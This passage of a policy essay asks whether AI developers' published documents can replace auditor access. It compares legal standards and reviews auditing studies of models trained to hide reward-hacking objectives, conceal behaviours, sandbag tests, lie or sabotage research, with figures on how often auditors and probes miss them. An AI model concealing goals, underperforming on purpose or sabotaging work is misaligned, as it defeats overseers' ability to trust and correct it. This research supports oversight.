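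These powers are strong, but they belong to the Commission, and an academic or non-profit can use them only as an expert the Commission has appointed. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a model provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the most experienced testers, since they often work under agreements with developers.

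The 2026 amendments to the AI Act further weakened the documents-first approach for some products. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), lets the AI Office carry out on-site inspections and impose fines. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that a company sells and runs on its own model.

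For those systems, the new provision on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page gives the AI Office two overlapping powers. The AI Office can use the source-code power in Article 74(13), which comes with the two conditions. It can also order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them, and the text attaches no condition about documents to this power. A company would presumably argue that the older conditions still protect its source code, while the AI Office could reply that the newer power does not depend on them.

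National authorities have a harder time getting information. If one of them can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside, it must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get that information. It can then send the AI Office a reasoned request. The authority therefore has to prove its need, but the AI Office decides what is relevant and has 30 days to hand it over.

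American civil procedure applies a stricter test to a narrower kind of material. Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protects documents that one side or its consultants prepare for a lawsuit. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the other side can obtain them by showing that it has "substantial need" of them and cannot get their "substantial equivalent" elsewhere without undue hardship. Suppose a factory's engineer photographs a broken machine the day after an accident, expecting a lawsuit, and the owner then scraps the machine. The injured worker's lawyer can show the need for the photographs without having seen them, because nobody can take new ones. If the machine were still there, the lawyer could send another engineer to photograph it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a log describing a training checkpoint that the company has since deleted, although a reviewer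 who is not suing anyone cannot use the rule.

Rule 26 has changed recently, but not in this respect. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025) lists it among the amended rules. The amendment to Rule 26(f), which covers early planning between the parties, requires them to raise disputes over privileged documents sooner (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) mentions a further proposal to amend Rule 26, which went out for public comment in August 2025 and is not yet law.

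### When the holder must show that the substitute is good enough

The US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 reverses the burden. It applies when a defendant in a criminal trial wants to use classified information, for instance when a former intelligence officer says the agency approved the conduct. Once the judge has ruled that the defence may use the information, the government can ask under section 6 to substitute a summary, or a statement admitting the facts the information would tend to prove. The judge must allow this if the substitute gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence as the original would.

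This test has two features that most arrangements for AI lack. First, the substitute must let the recipient do what they need to do with it, so an accurate summary can still fail. Second, the judge who decides can read both versions. If the judge rejects the summary and the government still refuses to disclose, the judge can dismiss the charges or take a lesser step, such as striking out a witness's testimony. The government therefore has good reason to write an adequate summary.

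The defendant must first give notice of the classified information and establish its relevance, which is easier for a former officer who already knows the secret. When the defence has never seen the material, section 4 of the same Act usually governs. A judge may then review the government's proposed deletions or summary without the defence present, and has to guess what a defence lawyer would have noticed.

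The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also puts the burden on the holder, but more loosely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. Its purpose is to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company that signs the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the company can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts.

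A company using the first exception is in effect offering existing evidence as a substitute for a new outside test, and it has to justify the substitution. The second exception applies whether or not the documents are adequate. A company could search honestly, find no suitable evaluator, and release a risky model based on its own tests, without anyone having shown that those tests were good enough.

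The Code's opening principles include a tougher standard. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Few system cards could meet that test for a dangerous capability, since failing to elicit a capability rarely proves that the model lacks it. But the company is the first to judge its own evidence, and it also has some discretion over how much evaluators see. The Future of Life Institute lists activations, gradients and model versions with the fewest safeguards as examples of adequate access, while Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code never specifies what "appropriate" access means in practice. They proposed their access levels partly to fill this gap.

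The public gets much less information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when necessary to reduce risks, though models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt. Under the Code, these summaries are therefore meant to inform the public, and outside testing is a separate duty.

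### Researchers and platforms under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act divides the burden of proof. It allows approved researchers to obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. According to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the Act treats such access as indispensable in certain cases. Researchers apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, that they can keep the data secure, and that the access is necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks or the measures against them.

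If the coordinator passes the request on, the platform has 15 days to object. It can object only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another means of access, or other data, that would be "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose. The coordinator then decides.

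This division seems sensible because the researchers know what they want to find out and the platform knows what data it has. But researchers can hardly explain why they need a dataset they have never heard of. The delegated act that took effect in October 2025 therefore requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, and provides for mediation when a platform still objects. Article 40 gives researchers no general right to an AI developer's test logs or unreleased models. A comparable rule for frontier AI would probably also need an inventory of the evaluations a company had run, the model versions it had tested and the records it had kept.

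| Rule | Who must show what | Standard | What that party can already see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74(13) | Authority: source code is needed | Necessary, and other checks exhausted or insufficient | Full documentation and datasets |
| AI Act, Article 92, compliance route | AI Office: documents fall short | "Insufficient" | Whatever it obtained under Article 91 |
| AI Act, Article 92, systemic-risk route | AI Office: reasons for the request | No documents-first test | Varies; may include an expert alert |
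| Federal Rule 26(b)(3) | Party seeking the material | Substantial need, no substantial equivalent | Its own evidence and other disclosures |
| Classified Information Procedures Act, section 6 | Government: summary is adequate | Substantially the same ability to make a defence | Everything |
| Code of Practice, external evaluation | Developer: an exception applies | Comparable safety, or reasonable search efforts | Everything about its own models |
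| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researcher: access is needed; platform: alternative is adequate | Necessary and proportionate; appropriate and sufficient | Researcher: public data and inventory; platform: everything |

### Two courts and the same DNA software

Two American murder cases turned on something very like the substitution claim. Both involved TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples in which several people's DNA is mixed together. It produces a likelihood ratio:

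LR = P(DNA data | suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | unrelated person contributed instead)

Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele, had published studies of its accuracy but kept the source code a trade secret. In each case the defence wanted the code for a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method, the test that both states' courts then applied to new scientific evidence in criminal cases. The courts had to decide whether the published studies were enough without the code.

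In April 2022, Chief Judge DiFiore, writing for New York's highest court in *The People v. John Wakefield*, held that the hearing did not require disclosure of TrueAllele's code. The prosecution had presented about 25 validation studies, in which testers ran the program on samples whose contributors they knew, and it identified the right people and excluded the wrong ones. Mark Perlin, the company's founder, had co-written most of the studies, but laboratories had carried out four independently, including two by the state police laboratory that handled the samples in this case. The court acknowledged the worry about Perlin's interest but gave more weight to the results, which nobody had disputed.

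The defence had made a weak case for access. It submitted an affidavit from Ranajit Chakraborty, a former member of the state's DNA subcommittee, who argued that nobody could meaningfully validate TrueAllele without the code. But it called no expert at the hearing and, after prosecutors refused its request, never filed a motion showing a "particularized need". The discovery law then in force did not cover the code, because the prosecutors didn't have it. DiFiore's opinion is therefore partly about a request that the defence failed to pursue, so its result is weaker support than it seems for the general claim that published studies can replace code.

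A New Jersey appeal court had ruled the other way a year earlier, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett near a fatal shooting, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver whose DNA sample was unsuitable for traditional analysis. The court held that a defendant who showed a particularised need could have the source code and development records under a protective order. It told trial judges to consider whether the request had a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it was; how to protect the company's secrets; and anything else particular to the case.

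By then there were 36 validation studies, seven of them published in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those seven and an adviser on the other. But the judges objected mainly that none of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, which filed a brief, added that the version of the software used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution relied on.

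The two courts were partly answering different questions. Validation on known samples is good evidence that a method generally works, and it would expose a program that often picked the wrong person, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the ratio. In the New York case, for example, the police laboratory calculated a probability of 1 in 1,088 for an unrelated person from DNA on the back of the victim's collar. TrueAllele, using faint signals that the laboratory disregarded, gave a ratio of 170 quintillion in favour of the defendant being a contributor. A test on a known sample can show that the program picks the right person, but not whether that ratio should have been a thousand times smaller. The New Jersey judges similarly wrote that a likelihood ratio, unlike a breathalyser reading, has no true value to check it against.

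Likewise, nobody can later check a developer's estimate that catastrophic risk is "very low" against a correct figure, so a reviewer has to examine how the developer reached that estimate.

One way to check a ratio without seeing the code is to compare it with the results of other programs. The National Law Review describes another TrueAllele case in which five unaffiliated programs had produced a similar ratio. The court accepted the software, which was supported by 42 validation studies, and refused access to the code. Agreement between programs is reassuring if they don't all use the same modelling assumptions.

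The New Jersey judges also relied on errors in comparable software, though their evidence for this was uneven. The better example was FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. Reviewers who obtained its code found a step that dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without notifying the user. They found no sign in the publications or validation material that the program was supposed to do this. The documents described a program that differed from the one in use, and reading more documents would not reveal that kind of mistake.

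The other example was STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele. The opinion's introduction suggests that court-ordered access to the code exposed STRmix's errors, but the judges later accept that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) responded within two weeks that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. In a brief in a later case, the State of New Jersey accused one of the experts of mischaracterising the STRmix errors. Both are interested parties, but the episode still looks like better evidence for testing than for reading code.

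Most courts had sided with the company. The New Jersey judges counted 18 that had refused independent review of the code, and in March 2021 The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported the company's count of 20 failed attempts by defence teams. The judges were not persuaded by the numbers. Many of the decisions relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling, made when there were only two published studies, both co-written by Perlin. Later courts had cited that ruling without re-examining its basis, and the judges called the result a "house of cards".

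The New York Appellate Digest (2022) notes that it remains open whether a future defendant could obtain TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, as Judge Rivera suggested. Rivera agreed with upholding the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming, but thought the trial court had been wrong to admit the TrueAllele results without access for the defence and outside experts. Cybergenetics now says that it provides confidential access to the source code, which makes it harder to believe that such access would ruin the company.

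Neither decision binds anyone who reviews frontier models. A murder defendant has a constitutional right to present a defence and could spend decades in prison if the software is wrong, whereas an academic who doubts a system card has no such right, and the people at risk if the card is wrong are not parties to any case. But the judges had to work out what published tests can and can't establish about software that its owner keeps secret, and their reasoning on that question applies well beyond criminal law.

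### When proving the need requires the access

Rules that put the burden of proof on the requester can be criticized as circular, because the best proof that a document is inadequate is often in the material it leaves out. If a reviewer must produce that proof before getting access, a company that has hidden a serious problem is better protected from review than one that has openly described a small one.

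In the earlier worked example, 80 of the 840 models with an honest negative report were dangerous. If all 840 reports read alike and are the only evidence, no standard of proof can separate the dangerous models from the others. A reviewer who has to show that a particular report is wrong will always fail, so all 80 dangerous models will escape further examination. If the reviewer only has to show that such tests often miss things, every request for inspection will succeed, and 760 of the 840 inspections will find nothing.

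The objection is weaker against some rules than others. An authority using Article 74(13) already has the training data and internal documentation, and it can satisfy the second condition by exhausting the other checks alone. Rule 26(b)(3) depends largely on whether there are alternatives to the protected document, which a lawyer can often investigate without seeing it. The objection is strongest where the requester has only what the company chose to publish and must still demonstrate a specific error. Wakefield comes close to that situation, because the court treated the published results as undisputed while the defence lacked the code it said it needed to dispute them.

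Pickett's lawyers proved indirectly that they needed to see TrueAllele's code. Their expert, Nathaniel Adams, had never seen it, but he had reviewed the code of FST and STRmix. In a 24-page declaration, he described how engineers normally verify software, which records would show whether this had been done, and why the company's terms of inspection would prevent a proper review. The judges found this evidence sufficient when combined with the errors in similar programs and the gap in the published studies, and they did not require proof of a bug in TrueAllele.

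An AI reviewer could argue in much the same way. Suppose a system card reports that a model can't help with a certain attack, but the company tested only a version that often refuses. The reviewer could point out that refusals can hide capability, cite other models whose scores rose once testers removed the refusals, and ask for the helpful-only version. The reviewer could do this without inside knowledge of the model, but only if the card described the test, so a company that published less would be harder to challenge. A rule that accepted indirect proof would therefore also need to set a minimum level of disclosure, or let the reviewer cite a missing description as grounds for the request.

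### Ways to grant access without granting everything

A protective order resolves most objections based on trade secrets, because it restricts the recipient to using secret material for a stated purpose and penalizes leaks. The court must still decide whether the requester needs the material, but the order reduces the harm if the court grants access by mistake. If an inspection finds nothing and nothing leaks, the company has lost some staff time.

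The terms of access matter, though. Cybergenetics had offered Pickett's expert a supervised look at the code, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The expert could not have run the code. Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the program's roughly 170,000 lines. The company later relaxed some of its terms but kept the restriction on notes and the liability. The judges concluded that such terms would prevent a meaningful review. They noted that a model order for patent cases in northern California, where the secrets can be very valuable, lets experts print portions of the code and imposes no financial liability.

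Access on terms like the company's is a poor substitute for proper access. AI developers could offer something similar, such as an hour with an unreleased model while a lawyer watches. The EU's ban on constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation is useful here because it covers the conditions of access as well as outright refusal.

A company that does not trust critics with its secrets may accept a neutral expert. New Jersey's Supreme Court did something similar in State v. Chun (2008), when it ordered the maker of a breathalyser to hand over its source code for independent review, and the reviewers found significant errors. A neutral expert can also compare a summary with the original, as the judge does in a classified case, and report only whether the summary is fair. But a neutral expert may search less hard for problems. The judges in Pickett preferred an expert working for somebody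 in the defendant's position, and warned that programmers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. This could be a serious weakness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because finding one may depend on trying approaches that the developer would not have thought of.

Requesters should still bear some of the burden. New Jersey's courts refuse to support an "unfocused, haphazard search for evidence", and in 2020 the same appeal court overturned an order to produce the algorithms of a ballistics-imaging device because nothing concrete in the record supported it. A frontier developer could face requests from competitors, litigants hoping to find something embarrassing, and people who want to misuse the model. NTIA recommends vetting researchers and limiting what they can reach, and notes that the access they need depends on the question. Inputs and outputs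 may be enough to detect discrimination, while assessing what thieves could do with stolen weights may require much more. If requesters name the claim they doubt and the least access that would settle it, their requests are fairly easy to judge and hard to use for an unfocused search.

Staged access lets the requester prove the need a little at a time. The Commission's 2026 regulation has a version of this for AI companies that face a fine and want to see the evidence, which may contain other firms' secrets. The accused company receives the documents cited against it with the secrets redacted. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but may not show it to their client. If they find something the client needs, they have a week to ask the Commission for a version the client can see. Their request is much less circular because they have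 already read the document they are arguing about. A developer could similarly let two or three outside reviewers read a redacted appendix in full and say whether it justified further testing.

In the worked example, suppose a short first inspection, such as a week with the test logs, raises a serious doubt about 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Then 132 models (56 dangerous and 76 harmless) would go on to full access instead of 840, and the inspection would miss 24 dangerous models. If the company allowed only handwritten notes and a few hours, the inspection might raise a doubt about just 30% of the dangerous models and miss 56. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the first inspection must allow enough time and access to find problems. Otherwise, the company could add the reviewer's failure to find a problem to the documents it offers in place of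 full access.

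## Experiments that vary how much a reviewer can see

The worked examples so far use invented numbers because nobody knows how often reviewers of real frontier models miss a dangerous one. Researchers can measure something close to this rate by giving reviewers models with flaws that the researchers planted or already know about, then varying what the reviewers can see. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. The later experiments described below support that claim for some tasks but not others.

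### A trained network in place of the auditor

The most systematic comparison is by Goyal and colleagues, who published it in November 2026. They point out that companies and auditors argue over access to the model but rarely discuss how much data or computing power an audit needs. To find out when more of one could make up for less of another, they replaced the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do a single audit task. Their method goes roughly as follows:

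1. Choose what the auditor wants to find out, such as whether a model's reply is a lie, and a way to score the answers.
2. Pick a combination of access, data and compute.
3. Train the probe on examples with known answers, using only what that combination allows, and score it on new examples.
4. Repeat this for every combination on a grid, trying several probe designs and keeping the best score for each combination.
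5. Draw lines through the combinations that scored the same.

These lines are level curves, like contour lines on a map. If a curve connects a point with little access and many queries to one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other and do equally well. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's final output. The next level adds the raw score or probabilities behind that output, and each further level adds one more hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's calculation), working back from the output towards the input. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. Even at the lowest level of access, the auditor sees how the model responds to individual inputs, so no point on the grid corresponds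 to reading a system card.

### Where more queries did more than access

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each of which takes five numbers and answers yes or no. One of the five marks which of two groups the case belongs to. The probe received a classifier's responses to between 4 and 100 queries and had to estimate the fairness gap, meaning the difference between the two groups' average results. The score was the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimated gap Δ̂ and the true gap Δ over N estimates:

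MAE = (1/N) Σ |Δ̂ᵢ − Δᵢ|

If two classifiers have true gaps of 0.20 and 0.30 and the probe estimates 0.25 and 0.28, the MAE is 0.035.

With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the auditor got quite accurate estimates from the yes-or-no answers alone.

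This makes sense because the fairness gap is a property of the outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them, which looking inside the classifier does little to fix. If an auditor sends n queries, half from each group, and subtracts one group's average output from the other's, the standard error of the result is at most 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, found something similar when the auditor was a language model. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, and planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then had to work out what each network had learned. With a tool for running calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39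 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. It did as well when the tool returned only the network's predictions as when it also exposed the weights. Without the tool, and with the same brief instruction, it succeeded in only four of six runs on networks of 3,457 weights, even though the prompt contained all the weights.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to frontier models. An auditor can map a network that has ten or twenty inputs by querying it systematically, but nobody can test every prompt a language model might receive.

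### Where access was decisive

In Goyal and colleagues' manipulation task, an auditor sends a query, and a dishonest developer either reports the model's real response or passes off its response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for the task, and the probe had to identify the manipulated responses.

They scored it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives every response a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a random manipulated response scores higher than a random honest one:

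AUROC = P(score of a manipulated response > score of an honest response)

Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

When the probe received only the yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05. Even with full access, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, so the probe still often confused manipulated responses with honest ones. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, especially at the higher access levels.

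The set-up is artificial, but readers of a system card have much the same problem. They see answers that the developer reports, and they cannot tell from a plausible answer whether the model really gave it to that prompt. A reviewer who can query the same version of the model independently can check this much more simply, by sending the prompt again and comparing the answers.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from an existing dataset, in which each model judged whether statements were true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The average AUROCs show how access and data compare:

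| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as many transcripts helped slightly less than access to a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised it by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more data could replace the missing hidden layers. An access requirement that a regulator based on tests of one of these models could easily be wrong for another.

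The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new ones. When the lie consisted of choosing a different answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. In that case, more access made the results slightly worse, and more data often did too. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. This is a serious limitation for audits of frontier models, because auditors can't get labelled examples of a kind of deception that hasn't been discovered yet.

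The exact figures may be unreliable for other reasons too. Two of the three tasks use tiny classifiers. The published level curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which probably overstates the results for every combination, and a better audit method might get more from the same resources. The comparisons between tasks seem more reliable than the individual scores.

The text-only level of the lie task is the closest thing in these experiments to published documentation, since a company could in principle publish 3,000 transcripts. But the company would choose which transcripts to publish, and the researchers' probe could learn from transcripts only because someone had already labelled the lies.

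### Finding what a model was trained to hide

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues), which describes an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score from its training process at the expense of what its developers intended. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

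*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not. Advocates of access often find this result striking, but it involves one model and a single team at the lowest level of access, so the failure may partly reflect who was on that team. Weights and training data are also very different things to hand over, and the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

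A later replay of the game suggests that both mattered. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, reports that AI agents with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools solved the game 13% of the time, or 42% when the company ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to solving the game. The agents' developers had used the same game while building them, so the percentages may be too high. If searching the training data was that important, some useful access doesn't involve the model at all, but no system card includes a searchable copy of the training data.

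AuditBench covers far more models, and its results are less favourable to white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

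With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which use a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three are black-box, but they let the agent do things a chat window doesn't, such as write the start of the model's reply. White-box tools helped on some models, but none matched the best black-box tools overall, and one cut the success rate to 22.3%. On the hardest models to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

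Part of the explanation is that the agent used its tools badly. It often ignored a tool that would have helped, or followed a misleading reading instead of asking the model more questions. In one set of runs, a white-box tool raised the number of runs in which the agent found a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but a black-box tool raised it to 15 in 16. A more skilled auditor might get more from the same internals, but AuditBench can't measure how much more.

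Fine-tuning seems to help with a different problem, sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The team first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

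However, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the harmless models, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. This matters less to a reviewer checking a claim that a dangerous capability is absent, because the reviewer mainly needs to know what the model can do, not why it didn't do it earlier. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging that arises on its own may be harder to remove than the kind they planted. The results also come from one team and a handful of models, which isn't enough to provide reliable error rates.

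Models that make no effort to hide are much easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The authors did not vary the level of access.

### How far reading can go

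A negative black-box result can also reflect the choice of test. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that altering language models' internal states revealed substantial bias in some cases where the standard black-box test showed little. A different black-box test then supported the white-box finding, so someone limited to queries might also have found the bias if they had known which test to run.

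Access to a model's internals sometimes adds nothing to what a careful reviewer can learn from a transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave AI agents a transcript of a model doing something unexpected and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions for either of the two target models or for any of the three families of AI agent.

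The researchers got the right answers by making the change and running the model again, up to 30 times per prompt. Anybody with black-box access could do the same, so for this kind of question the ability to rerun the model was more useful than a view of its internals. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also apply their findings to the company's system cards, which use such tools to support statements about what a model believed while it was misbehaving. Most of these case studies don't say what a person could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much evidence the tools added.

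Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that people who had full research records and could run experiments reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at spotting sabotaged research. The best AI reviewers, which could only read, scored about 0.74, though the difference may be due to chance.

The closest thing to a test of published summaries comes from ordinary fairness auditing. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting which parolees in Georgia would reoffend and the other predicting who had public health insurance in New York. In one condition, the auditor received only aggregate counts of the model's right and wrong predictions for each racial group. In another, the auditor had individual records with the model's predictions. In a third, the records came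 without predictions, and the auditor had to train a copy of the model.

Aggregate statistics gave reliable estimates even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy, unless the noise was very heavy or the sample was small. Individual records, though more detailed, could be less reliable if the company supplied too few of them or left out an important variable. When the true disparity in the parole model was small, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records pointed to bias against the wrong group, as did a quarter of samples of 500 records. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, consistently made disparities look smaller than they were.

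Summary counts have been enough in at least one real investigation. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only these counts, without querying the model, to examine the tax administration's system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

An honest summary can therefore be better than poor access if it contains the numbers the question requires. Both conditions are hard to meet. In the simulation, the company never falsified its counts, and the auditor knew in advance which groups and errors to ask about. Zaccour and colleagues want companies to publish such statistics as a first check, with access to individual records for more thorough checks. It isn't clear what the equivalent table would contain for a claim that a frontier model lacks some capability, because a count of failed attempts is little evidence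 of how untried approaches would perform.

### How to test documents directly

No known trial compares reviewers who have only a published system card with reviewers who also have the model. The existing experiments mostly compare degrees of access or different tools, so they can't show how much a reviewer loses by having only the document. Goyal and colleagues mention documentation and logs as resources their method could add. But a small trained probe couldn't make much use of a 200-page card, so people or language models would have to replace it.

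Such a trial would need models with known flaws, harmless models to compare them with, and a way to keep reviewers from knowing which is which. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) offers a useful method. The researchers inserted each flaw behind the tool that answered the auditor's queries, and checked on all 32 models that flawed and clean versions responded in the same format.

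A separate team would then act as the developer, testing each model in the ordinary way without knowing about the planted flaws, and write a system card. For half of the models, writers who knew about the flaws would decide what to leave out, though they could not state anything false. Comparing the two halves would separate errors caused by weak tests from errors caused by selective reporting, a split that had to be assumed in the earlier worked example.

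The organisers would assign reviewers at random to one of five groups, with equal working time:

| Group | What reviewers receive |
|---|---|
| Documents only | The published card |
| Records | The card, with the test prompts, scoring rules and output logs |
| Black-box | The card and queries to the model |
| Deep access | The card, queries, activations and fine-tuning |
| Model only | Queries, without the card |

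The records group follows one of the access types listed by Brundage and colleagues, who treat evaluation materials as something auditors may need separately from the model. The model-only group measures how much a good card helps reviewers who already have access. The card may help them a lot, since they would know where to look.

Each reviewer would estimate the probability that each main claim in the card is false, and say what they think is wrong. The claims should include all four kinds: conduct, test scores, absent capabilities and safeguards. A flaw in a model can't make a claim about staff conduct false, so to test those claims the organisers would have to plant a discrepancy between the card and a set of invented company records. They should also score the explanations, because a reviewer who distrusts every card would catch every false one.

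As in Cen and Alur's account of audits, failing to find a difference would not show that there is none, so the trial should start from the presumption that documents fall short, and set a margin δ for how much accuracy is acceptable to lose. If A is the share of correct verdicts, the test is

H₀: A(access) − A(documents) ≥ δ, against H₁: A(access) − A(documents) < δ

Suppose that both groups really get 75% of verdicts right and that δ is 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

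n = 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.10² ≈ 232

independent verdicts. With a margin of 5 points, it needs about 930. That is a lot of expert time, and several verdicts on the same model are not really independent, so the organisers would need many models too. AI reviewers would make it affordable. AuditBench already includes nearly 900 investigations for each set of tools, and a smaller group of human experts could check whether the same pattern holds for them.

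The answer would still depend on how closely planted flaws resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect the flaws they planted may be easier to find than problems that arise during ordinary training, because they added each behaviour in a short, narrow round of extra training. The cards would also be artificial, unless a developer let its own staff write them under normal deadlines.

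## Studies of what published reports leave out

The experiments above mostly used models that researchers had built or altered, and none used a real system card. Other researchers study the documents that companies publish, without testing the models themselves. They usually list what a report should contain, then score a sample of reports on each item. This method identifies omissions fairly reliably, but it can't establish whether the missing information would have changed anyone's mind about the model. It also shows little about the quality of the tests, since a report that fully describes a poor test can get full marks.

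### How much readers learn about a test

One of the most detailed lists concerns tests of whether a model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting such tests. The standard applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Among other things, a report should state:

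- which threat the test relates to, and what score would rule the dangerous capability in or out
- how many questions there were, how the testers made the answer key, and who or what graded the answers
- which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to bring out its best performance
- how much the score varied between runs, and how human experts do on the same questions
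- what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion

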